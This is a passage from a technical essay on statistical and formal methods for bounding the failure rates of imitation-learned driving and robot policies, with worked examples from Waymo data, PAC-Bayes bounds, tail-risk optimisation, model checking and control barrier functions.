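Much less data is available for other companies. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Electrek put Tesla's unsupervised total at 380,000 miles in July 2026. Even with no crashes in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 8 crashes per million miles, roughly twice the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found.

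Waymo's record isn't direct evidence about imitation learning either. Its system isn't a policy learned from demonstrations alone, it drives on streets the company has mapped in advance, and it can signal a remote worker for help in confusing situations.

### When the policy or the road changes

Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each comparison. The pooled figure measures how the service has performed so far, but a new release could be better or worse.

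Testing each release from scratch is feasible only for common outcomes. Waymo's fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week. If every car ran a new release and none had a serious crash, it would take about three and a half weeks to show that the release was below the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. For deaths, the fleet would need well over a year to drive RAND's figure of 275 million miles.

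Old trials still provide some evidence about a new version of the policy if the change is small. If the new version acts exactly like the old one in all but a share q of runs, its failure rate is at most q higher. For deterministic policies with discrete actions, engineers can estimate q without driving by feeding the recorded observations from old trials into the new version and looking for the first action that differs. If 2,995 old trials had no failures and replaying them reveals no differences, the old failure rate and q are each below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Adding the two limits and the two chances of error puts the new failure rate below 0.2% with 90% confidence. With continuous actions, q is close to 1 after any retraining, so the bound is useless.

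Moving the same policy to a new area causes a similar problem. If no situation is more than twice as common there as in the old area, the failure rate can at most double. But if 5% of trips in the new area use roads of a kind the policy has never driven, the old trials can't rule out failure on all of them, so an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in the old area becomes about 5.1% in the new one.

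People are also bad at guessing which changes will affect a policy's performance. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) recoloured the scenes in five simulated robot tasks after training. The policy that picks up cans did much worse with a lime-green can on a beige floor, while turning a cube blue made little difference to the policy that lifts it. In IIHS's results, Waymo's crash rate also varied by city. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to launch.

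### The curse of rarity

A policy that fails a tenth as often takes ten times as many trials to measure with the same relative precision. This is because the typical relative error of an estimated failure rate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of trials and p is the share of trials in which the policy fails.

Liu and Feng (2024) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* and argue that it affects training as well as testing. Suppose a policy learns from practice runs in batches of 1,000 and crashes in one run out of 100,000. About 99% of the batches contain no crash, so they give no direct information about how to avoid one. In the other 1%, crashes appear at least 100 times as often as their true rate. The updates are correct on average, but each one is either uninformative about crashes or extremely noisy, and this gets worse as the policy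 improves and crashes become rarer.

Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about testing in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered software that may fail no more than once in a billion hours, a target for critical aircraft systems. Under the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

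They also looked at the problem from the viewpoint of someone who starts with no opinion, so that every failure rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this person should put the chance of another s clean hours at

t/(t + s)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give an even chance of no failure in the next thousand hours, and a one in eleven chance of none in the next ten thousand. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have been confident before the test, for example because the design is simple enough to analyse. A large neural network trained on recordings offers little basis for such confidence.

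### Exact bounds from a few dozen trials

Robot researchers often test a policy fewer than 50 times and report the share of successes. Careful statistics can at least prevent overclaiming from so few trials. Vincent and colleagues compute a lower limit on the success rate from the binomial distribution. The standard form of this limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the success rate at which a policy would have only a 5% chance of doing at least as well as it did in the tests.

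A policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with unfamiliar objects on the table, none of them red. The observed rate is 76%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is 64.1%. With another red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, and the lower bound is 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate can accept the policy in the first setting but not the second.

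Like all evidence from trials, these bounds assume independent runs under unchanged conditions, so a change in light at sunset can invalidate them. Under the Clopper–Pearson bound, even 50 successes in 50 trials show only that the success rate is above 94.2%, at 95% confidence.

Vincent and colleagues tighten the bound slightly by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This makes the bound as tight as possible on average, and it still holds 95% of the time in the long run. But after a perfect record, one draw in twenty gives a success rate of 100%. The standard bound never reaches 100%, so it seems the better choice for a safety claim.

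### Tuning and testing in the same environments

A team that tests many versions and keeps one that passed needs a stricter test. If ten versions each fail in exactly 1% of trials, the chance that at least one completes 299 trials without a failure is about 40%. Dividing δ by ten restores the guarantee and raises the requirement to 528 trials per version.

Training considers far more than ten versions. *PAC-Bayes bounds* extend the correction to a continuous range of policies, and *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) applies them to learning from demonstrations. An environment is one random draw of the conditions, such as the shape and position of a mug a robot has to grasp.

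1. Use the expert's demonstrations to build a probability distribution over policies, called the prior.
2. Draw N new environments.
3. Adjust the distribution so that policies drawn from it do well in these environments without moving too far from the prior.
4. Calculate the bound from the same N environments.

If the cost of a run is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

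failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in the N environments + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the prior. It has the same role as the number of versions tried. The demonstrations help by putting the prior near good policies, so the distribution needs to move only a little.

With N = 1,000, KL = 10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.093, so a policy that failed in 5% of the training environments could fail in up to 14% of new ones. If it never failed in training, a sharper version of the bound limits its failure rate to 1.7%. Testing a fixed policy in 1,000 separate trials without a failure would lower that limit to 0.3%, but the team couldn't also use those trials to improve the policy. To reach a limit of 0.1% with no failures, the team needs about 18,600 training environments if KL =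 10, compared with 2,995 fresh trials for the separate test.

The bound applies to the average performance of policies drawn at random from the adjusted distribution, so a single policy may do worse. The prior must not depend on the N environments, and new environments must come from the same distribution as they did. Because thousands of environments are necessary, they are usually simulated, and the guarantee then covers only performance in the simulator.

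### Comparing two policies

Sometimes the team only needs to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that lets the team check the results after every pair of trials. With an ordinary test, the team can check only once, after a fixed number of trials. Adding trials after an inconclusive result invalidates the test, for the same reason that extending 299 trials to 473 does.

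The team chooses an error limit and a maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the team uses the two success counts to either declare one policy better or continue, and each check uses up part of the allowed error. The limit has to hold for every combination of success rates in which the new policy is no better. If the policies are still too close at the maximum, the test ends without a decision.

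In simulations and on real robots, the method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier tests. The reduction was largest when the policies were hard to tell apart, and in one comparison across several tasks the method saved more than 160 simulated runs.

This helps only a little when failures are rare. An ordinary test needs about 18,500 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% at 95% confidence. Cutting that by a third would still leave more than 12,000. The test also assumes that starting conditions are drawn independently from one distribution, and it only compares the policies, so the better one may still be unsafe.

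### Staging the danger and simulating it

Engineers can reduce the number of trials much further by staging the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one drive out of 10,000. If the policy gets through 299 staged cut-ins without a crash, engineers can be 95% confident that it crashes in fewer than 1% of cut-ins. At that rate, cut-ins would cause fewer than one crash per million drives. Supporting the same claim with ordinary drives would take about 3 million of them without a crash.

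The frequency of cut-ins can come from recordings of human traffic, but the staged cut-ins must be as varied and severe as real ones. The result also gives no limit on crashes from other causes, including those that nobody thought to stage.

In a simulator, engineers can use *importance sampling* to make many kinds of dangerous events more frequent than in reality, then count each resulting crash for proportionally less. If hard braking is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, a crash that follows it counts as one thousandth of a crash. The estimated failure rate is still correct on average, and the team needs far fewer runs. But raising the share of some events lowers the share of others. If fog ends up at a tenth of its natural frequency, most test campaigns will contain few or no crashes in fog, and their estimated failure rates will be too low, with no sign that anything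 is missing.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but they can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

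A team can use real trials to correct for errors in a simulator. It repeats each real trial in simulation, runs a very large number of extra simulated trials, and then adjusts the simulated failure rate by the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the matched pairs. If r is the correlation between the paired outcomes, the best version of this adjustment reduces the number of real trials needed for a given precision by a fraction r², which is about half when r is 0.7 and about four fifths when r is 0.9.

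This works well for a robot that fails in a fifth of its attempts. When failures are rare, the matched pairs may contain no real failure, and then they can't show whether the simulator predicts real failures. Even if all n pairs agree, the rule of three only shows that real and simulated outcomes differ in fewer than about 3/n of trials. To trust the simulator to within one failure in a million, the team would again need 3 million real trials, unless it has some other reason to believe the simulator is accurate.

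## Average performance against worst-case assurance

Suppose one policy earns a return of 1 in 99.9% of its runs and −100 in the rest, while another earns 0.85 every time. The first policy has the higher average, 0.899. But its worst 1% of runs average −9.1, because one in ten of them earns −100 and the others earn 1. The second policy's worst 1% average 0.85.

Engineers borrow two measures from finance to describe the worst outcomes in such a distribution. The *value at risk* at level α is the return at the edge of the worst α share of runs. With α = 1%, it is 1 for the risky policy and 0.85 for the steady one, so the risky policy looks better. It would look just as good if each failure lowered the return by a million units, because value at risk doesn't depend on how low returns fall within the worst share. *Tail risk* is the average return within that share, so it does depend on how bad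 those runs are.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give another reason to prefer tail risk. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Tail risk is easier to optimise because it has a convenient formula:

tail risk = max over σ of [σ − E(max(0, σ − X))/α]

X is the return of one run. For the risky policy, the best choice is σ = 1. A failure falls 101 units short of that and happens in 0.1% of runs, so the tail risk is 1 − 0.101/0.01 = −9.1. (Many papers use α for the other 99%, so their α = 0.99 refers to the same worst 1%.)

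### What a small imitation gap leaves open

If the expert drives like the steady policy, the risky policy has an imitation gap of −0.049, which means it performs better than the expert on average even though it is far more dangerous.

Even when the gap between expert and learner is zero under every reward in a class, one can be less safe than the other. Suppose the expert touches the kerb for one step in every run. The learner is a mixture that picks a policy at random at the start of each run. In 99% of runs it never touches the kerb, and in the other 1% it drives along the kerb for 100 steps. Both average one step per run, so if their other features also match, the gap is zero. But in its worst 1% of runs, the learner touches the kerb for 100 times as many steps as the expert. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) similarly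 points out that a learner can closely match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, and still have a tail risk far from the expert's.

A guarantee about whole runs also bounds tail risk, but a useful bound takes more demonstrations. If the learner departs from the expert in at most a share q of runs, and returns span a range R, their average returns over the worst share α of runs differ by at most qR/α, since all the differing runs could be among the worst. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, 1,700 demonstrations bring q down to 1%, which gives no useful bound for the worst 1% of runs. To keep the learner's average over those runs within 0.01R of the expert's, q has to be 0.01%, which takes about 170,000 demonstrations.

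### Four objectives and three routes

An engineer can protect a policy against bad luck within a run, a wrong guess about the reward, or an environment that differs from the training one. In this made-up example, a car has three routes to choose from:

- The bridge earns 10, but in one run out of 1,000 the car slides on ice and the return is −400. In snow it slides in one run out of 20.
- The hill road passes a school. It earns 9 if the expert doesn't mind driving past schools, and −1 if the expert does. The demonstrations leave a 10% chance that the expert minds. In snow the car gets stuck and earns 0.
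- The ring road always earns 6.

| Route | Average return | Worst 1% of runs | Worst 10% of plausible rewards | Average in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9.59 | −31 | 9.59 | −10.5 |
| Hill | 8 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Ring road | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first two columns use the reward averaged over the expert's possible views, and the first three assume that it never snows, as in training.

Maximising expected return selects the bridge. Optimising for tail risk over runs selects the hill, which never has a disastrous run. Optimising for tail risk over plausible rewards selects the bridge again, because the bridge's danger comes from chance, not from uncertainty about how bad sliding is. Optimising for the best result in the worst weather selects the ring road.

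When a paper calls its policy "risk-averse", the term may therefore mean any of these. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) points out that most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning assumes a known reward and guards against random events or uncertain dynamics. Its method instead guards against uncertainty about the reward.

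### A bound on the loss under plausible rewards

A team that learns a policy from a few demonstrations does not know the expert's exact reward, but may want to know how much return it could be losing. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to bound this loss for any policy, however the team obtained it. They measure the loss as regret, which is the difference in return between that policy and the best possible policy for the reward.

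1. Assume a model of the expert. In theirs, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. With c = 0 the expert acts at random, and with a large c the expert almost always picks the best action.
2. Draw N rewards from the posterior, the probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time at more probable rewards. They scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, since doubling a reward would double the loss without changing anyone's behaviour.
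3. For each sampled reward, plan the best policy and subtract the return of the policy under evaluation. The result is the loss under that reward.
4. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
5. Report the loss at position N(1 − α) + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

With 1,000 sampled rewards and α = 5%, a plain estimate would use the 950th smallest loss, while the formula uses the 961st. The extra 11 places allow for the chance that the sample contains too few bad rewards. Using more computing time to sample more rewards makes this correction smaller relative to the sample size, but narrowing the spread of the losses takes more demonstrations or a better prior. The formula also treats the sampled rewards as independent, although they come from a random walk whose neighbouring steps resemble each other.

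Brown and Niekum compared their bound with an older one by Syed and Schapire, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality. They used 200 random 9-by-9 gridworlds with eight kinds of terrain, and evaluated policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm.

| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's bound (α = 5%) | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

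The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to get down to 0.94. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns of any two policies in these gridworlds can differ by at most 10, so all three of the older bound's values are too large to be informative. The new bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases.

The new bound improves on Syed and Schapire's because of what it assumes about the expert. Syed and Schapire's bound uses only average feature totals and has to hold for every allowed reward, including those that the demonstrations make very unlikely. The new bound uses the expert's actions, so a detour around a patch of terrain counts as evidence that the terrain has a low reward. This works only if the model of the expert is roughly right. The expert in the comparison above was optimal. When Brown and Niekum made the expert act at random in 20% of steps but set c to 50,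 the true loss often exceeded the bound, because the calculation treated random moves as deliberate. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds again. Brown and Niekum leave open how to choose c for a particular expert.

They also tested whether the bound can rank policies, using one demonstration of 100 steps in a driving simulator. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but had no collisions. For comparison, they calculated the loss under the worst possible reward, as in Syed and Schapire's game.

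| Policy | Collisions | Loss under the worst reward | Brown and Niekum's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case calculation ranks the only safe policy last because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, and the worst-case reward puts all its weight on the feature where the two differ most. The new bound ranks the policies correctly, but each loss in it is an average over runs, so it doesn't limit how badly a single run can go.

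### Training a policy for the tail

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method that trains a classifier to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, while the policy learns through practice runs to fool the classifier. Santara and colleagues found that on several simulated tasks, GAIL's policies had more very bad runs than the experts. RAIL adds a penalty to GAIL's objective for the tail risk of a run's total cost, with α = 10% and costs derived from the classifier.

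The table shows the average return in the worst 10% of runs, with the paper's costs converted to returns. In Reacher, a simulated arm moves to a target, and in the other tasks a simulated body walks, runs or hops.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.34 | −13.25 | −9.41 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
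| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on all five tasks. Santara and colleagues report average cost only as training curves, in which RAIL converged almost as fast as GAIL and sometimes faster. The curves show no sign of a large loss in average return, but they are too noisy to rule out a small one.

RAIL reduces tail risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk. Lacotte and colleagues instead minimise the average cost while keeping tail risk no worse than the expert's. If the expert is reckless, this limit is easy to meet and offers little protection.

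Brown, Niekum and Petrik's method, BROIL, deals with uncertainty about the reward. It maximises

λ · (average over plausible rewards) + (1 − λ) · (tail risk over plausible rewards)

where the engineer chooses λ between 0 and 1. If the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states and actions, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. A grid with 3,600 cells took about two minutes on a laptop. To see what λ does, apply the same formula to the runs of the two policies at the start of this section. The risky policy wins only if λ is above about 0.995. The steady policy gives up 0.049 units of average return and gains 9.95 in the tail, so even a small weight on the tail is enough to select it.

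Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on deciding when to replace parts in an ageing factory machine. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive, especially if the machine is old. The policy never replaces anything at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes earlier. Brown and colleagues say that lowering λ from 1 to 0 causes a small loss in expected return and a large gain in the tail.

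In a second test, a single demonstration avoided red cells on a grid but didn't show how bad they were. When BROIL measured tail risk using the loss relative to the demonstrator, its most cautious policy never entered a red cell. When it used the return itself, even the most cautious policy took a short cut through one, because white cells might carry penalties too and the detour crosses more of them. Brown and colleagues warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety and that its policies may not match a person's idea of safe behaviour.

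The linear program can't handle continuous states or unknown dynamics, but Javed and colleagues' version can because it learns from practice runs. It scores each run under every plausible reward, which takes more computation but no extra runs.

### Why the tail takes more runs to measure

Of n runs, only αn fall in the worst-performing fraction α, the tail. If returns vary about as much within the tail as they do overall, estimating the tail's average return as precisely as the overall average takes roughly 1/α times as many runs.

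The formula for tail risk gives the same rate. It divides the average shortfall below σ by α, which magnifies any error in that average. But the shortfall is nonzero in only an α share of runs, so its variance is at most αR², where R is the range of returns. The typical error of a tail estimate from n runs is therefore at most about √(αR²/n)/α = R/√(αn), and the number of runs needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1/α.

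Santara and colleagues calculated each figure from 50 runs, so each average of the worst 10% covers about five runs. On Walker, the expert's return was at least about 5,400 in nine runs out of ten, but the worst 10% averaged 2,311. About three early falls among those five runs could produce this difference, so RAIL's apparent lead over the expert on Walker may be luck.

When failures are rare, even 1,000 trials can give a poor estimate of tail risk. If an engineer tests the risky policy that many times, there is a 37% chance that no trial fails. The estimated tail risk is then 1, which is better than the steady policy's. With one failure the estimate is −9.1, and with two it is −19.2. By the zero-failure formula, it takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

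Training also has few tail runs to work with, and only those runs affect the penalty. If the tail is the worst 1%, a batch of 1,000 practice runs contains ten of them. Tail risk over reward functions is easier to calculate, since a computer can draw more plausible ones without anyone driving. But the least likely reward functions also depend most on the prior and the model of the expert.

### Robust training on a real robot

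Training a robot for the worst case can make it worse at its ordinary job. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises hand gestures that turn this behaviour on and off. Another maps laser scanner readings to one of seven movements.

The training method for the laser network puts an upper limit on the network's error over whole sets of possible readings. This guarantees that the robot never drives forward when the scanner shows an obstacle within 20 cm. Level 1 of the guarantee requires at least three neighbouring laser rays to detect the obstacle. Level 2 requires only one, and level 3 covers a wider range of readings on the other rays. Each network was then tested in seven scenarios, such as a narrow hallway and a path around boxes.

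| Training | Accuracy on held-out recordings | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Yet Lechner and colleagues found laser readings that make the ordinary network drive forward with a large object 10 cm away. The other three networks are provably immune to this, so the seven scenarios alone are misleading about which network is safest. The failures at levels 1 and 2 all happened while driving forward, close to the situations the guarantee covers.

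The gesture network was trained with *adversarial training*, which slightly changes each training image in the way that most increases the network's error. When training changed each pixel by up to one brightness step out of 256, the robot misread two gestures, the same number as after ordinary training. When the changes were up to two steps, which people still can't see, it misread 18.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models to see whether larger networks and newer training methods solve the problem. In a driving simulator, most models with ordinary training completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without leaving the road, but no model could drive safely after adversarial training against larger input changes. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in autumn and at night, which were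 missing from the training data. Across all the tasks, the loss in ordinary accuracy was about ten times the improvement from the newer methods. These results cover networks and training methods from 2021 and 2022 and may not hold for current ones.

### How much of the trade-off is unavoidable

The steady policy has a safer tail than the risky one, but its average return is 0.049 units lower. More data can't remove this trade-off, because both distributions are known exactly. Avoiding it would require finding a third policy.

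Demonstrations can, however, remove uncertainty about the reward. If they leave only one plausible reward, the average over the worst rewards equals the average over all of them, and the trade-off that BROIL manages disappears. In the route example, one recording of how the expert treats a school could settle whether the hill is worth 9 or −1. More demonstrations from places without a school would leave the trade-off unchanged.

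Some losses come from protecting against things that can't happen. A car that takes the ring road averages 3.59 units less return than one that takes the bridge, and in a place without snow it gains nothing from the worst-weather guarantee. In the test with the red cells, Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a method that assumes the worst possible reward. BROIL did better both on average and in the tail, so the other method's extra caution hadn't made it safer. However, they measured both methods over the same plausible rewards that BROIL had optimised for, which favours BROIL. Narrowing the set of environments or rewards is also risky, because the guarantee no longer covers whatever the engineer removes.

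In other cases, training fails to find a policy that does well on both average performance and worst-case assurance. The analysis of the laser-guided robot assumes that no correct action in the data contradicts the safety rule. If so, a single policy could obey the rule and still follow the person. The level 3 network got only 57.3% of its own training examples right, so it can't have been close to such a policy. The training method may also overestimate the worst case and so restrict the network more than the rule requires.

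In one encouraging case from the 2022 tests, Lechner and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to recognise the robot's gestures. They combined adversarial training with small harmful changes to the network's own weights. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on new images from 85.9% to 88.9%, and accuracy under attack on held-out images from 20.8% to 89.7%. The first increase is within the variation between training runs, but accuracy on new images clearly did not fall much. Still, a smaller network with ordinary training reached 94.1% on new images. For the laser network at the strictest safety level, using sixteen times as many parameters raised accuracy only from 51.8% to 53.9%, far below the 80% that the robot needs to work acceptably.

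## Using models and safety constraints in place of data

Lechner and colleagues' rule for the laser-guided robot covered every scanner reading in a set, including readings nobody had recorded. They obtained that guarantee from a calculation about the network rather than from trials. If engineers also have a model of how the system moves, they can calculate what will happen over a whole run from every starting state in a region.

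A safety proof based on a model applies to the model and may not hold for the real system. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The same formula gives the stopping distance at any other speed, without demonstrations. But on a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the car needs 80 metres, so a proof that assumes 40 no longer applies.

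### Checking the policy during training

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) adds a safety check to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Besides the demonstrations and features, the engineer supplies a model with finitely many states, a list of unsafe states, and a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The engineer must also supply one policy that already meets the limit, though it can be a useless one, such as a policy that stays in the first cell of a grid.

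1. Learn a candidate policy by matching the expert's feature expectations.
2. Use a *model checker*, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to find the candidate's chance of reaching an unsafe state.
3. If the chance is within the limit, keep the candidate. Otherwise generate a counterexample, which is a set of paths into unsafe states whose total probability exceeds the limit.
4. Find reward weights that separate the expert from the kept policies, and the kept policies from the counterexamples. Plan the best policy for these weights and go back to step 2.

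Each time a candidate fails the check, the algorithm puts more weight on avoiding counterexamples and less on imitation. It returns a policy that meets the limit in the model and is at least as close to the expert's feature expectations as the initial policy. In the worst case, it returns the initial policy.

Zhou and Li first tried this on an 8-by-8 grid, where the expert had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. None of the 10,000 demonstrations entered one. About 2,460 would have done so if the runs had been independent, so these were a selection of successes, which people also tend to record in practice. Ordinary apprenticeship learning learned where the goal was but not what to avoid, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. The new algorithm reduced this to 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and to 4.2% with a limit of 5%.

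In another test, the policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20 degrees while the cart was too far out on the same side.

| Limit | Chance of an unsafe state, in the model | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary apprenticeship learning) | 49.1% | 165 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
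| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. But safety reduces performance less than the table indicates, because the policy found under the 10% limit also meets the 20% limit and balances the pole for longer than the policy found under the 20% limit. The search also missed a better policy when a car had to climb a hill without speeding near the top. Under a 20% limit, the algorithm found a policy that never reached the top in time. The policy it found under a 30% limit did, with an 18.9% chance of speeding, so it would have met the 20% limit too.

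For the cart and the car, Zhou and Li had to build the model from sampled data. They measured performance in the simulator but safety only in the model, so the results don't show how often the cart actually reached an unsafe state. The number of states is another obstacle. One check took about 1.4 seconds for 64 grid cells and 23 seconds for 4,096, but a system with six variables that each take 100 values has a trillion states.

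### Inferring the rules from several safe drivers

Sometimes nobody can write down the safety constraints. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer them from people who have different goals but obey the same constraints, such as drivers on different routes. Their method, CoCoRL, uses recordings of several safe policies and a list of features. It assumes that each constraint caps a weighted sum of the feature expectations, w · μ ≤ ξ, but it doesn't require the weights, the caps or the number of constraints as inputs.

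If two policies with feature expectations μ₁ and μ₂ both obey a rule, then any mixture of them obeys it as well:

w · (λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂) = λ(w · μ₁) + (1 − λ)(w · μ₂) ≤ ξ

This is true for every rule of this form, so CoCoRL takes all weighted averages of the demonstrators' feature expectations, called the convex hull, and describes its flat faces as inequalities. For a new task, a planner then looks for the best policy that satisfies these inequalities.

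Inverse reinforcement learning can't replace this step. Suppose the rules allow each of two actions at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to toss a coin. A reward that makes the coin toss optimal must be equal for both actions, but then always choosing the same action is also optimal, even though it breaks the rules.

The hull can be very conservative. If one driver speeds for 4 seconds per trip and never tailgates, and another tailgates for 6 seconds and never speeds, CoCoRL accepts a policy that speeds for 2 seconds and tailgates for 3. But it rejects a policy that does neither, because nothing in its input indicates that speeding and tailgating are bad. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is justified without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, the demonstrators could all be obeying rules that the policy breaks. An engineer who knows that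 less speeding is always allowed could add that assumption to widen the set.

More demonstrators also widen it. Suppose each one is optimal for his or her own reward, and future tasks come from the same distribution of rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, CoCoRL then finds the best safe policy for a new task if the number of demonstrators k satisfies

k ≥ log(δ/V) / log(1 − δ/V)

where V is the number of corners of the true safe set. For δ = 0.05, this is about 1,060 demonstrators for 10 corners and 198,000 for 1,000 corners. Ten rules and six features can already produce on the order of 1,000 corners. Having fewer demonstrators costs return but not safety.

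That result treats each demonstrator's feature expectations as known. In practice they are averages over recorded runs, so a rule may be broken by a small amount ε. Lindner and colleagues state that d · log(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)) runs per demonstrator are enough, for d features and n rules. This count can be too small, because their proof leaves out a square when it applies a relative of Hoeffding's inequality. If each rule's cost is between 0 and 1 per step, Hoeffding's inequality itself gives

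log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

With six features, ten rules, 200 demonstrators, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is about 53,000 runs per demonstrator instead of 3,200.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on a simulated road intersection with computer-generated drivers. CoCoRL was consistently safe and earned high returns after about 200 demonstrations. When the planner couldn't find a policy inside the hull, the car fell back on standing still before the intersection. Rules learned from left and right turns also worked for driving straight on, and rules learned among defensive drivers worked among aggressive ones. The theory explains this transfer, because the rules limit what happens on the road rather than which actions the car takes. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed and distance limits.

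The guarantee fails if even one demonstrator is unsafe, or if a rule depends on something missing from the feature list. The rules also limit only the average over runs, so a single run can exceed the limit.

### Barrier functions and run-time filters

A *control barrier function* can protect every moment of every run. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. In every state, at least one available action must satisfy

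rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) With α = 1 per second, h may fall at a rate of 10 per second when it is 10, but only 1 per second when it is 1. It can get closer and closer to zero but never cross it.

For a car approaching a parked truck, the distance d is a poor choice of h. At 20 m/s and one metre away, d is still positive, but no braking can prevent the crash. A better choice is the distance left over after an emergency stop,

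h = d − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed and b the strongest possible braking. Full braking keeps this h constant, so there is always an action that satisfies the condition.

Engineers can use h as a *run-time safety filter* around any policy. At each step, the filter checks the policy's proposed action and, if it violates the condition, substitutes the closest action that satisfies the condition. Finding that action usually requires solving only a small optimisation problem. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the truck at 20 m/s and b is 5 m/s², so h is 10 metres. If the policy proposes coasting, h would fall by 20 metres per second, twice what the condition allows, so the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the policy proposes braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so it still holds after retraining.

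Finding a suitable h by hand is hard for complicated systems. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn one from recordings of safe behavior and a known model of the dynamics.

1. Record states and expert actions until every point in some region is within a distance ε of a recorded state.
2. Sample points from a thin layer around the region and label them unsafe. Nobody has to drive there.
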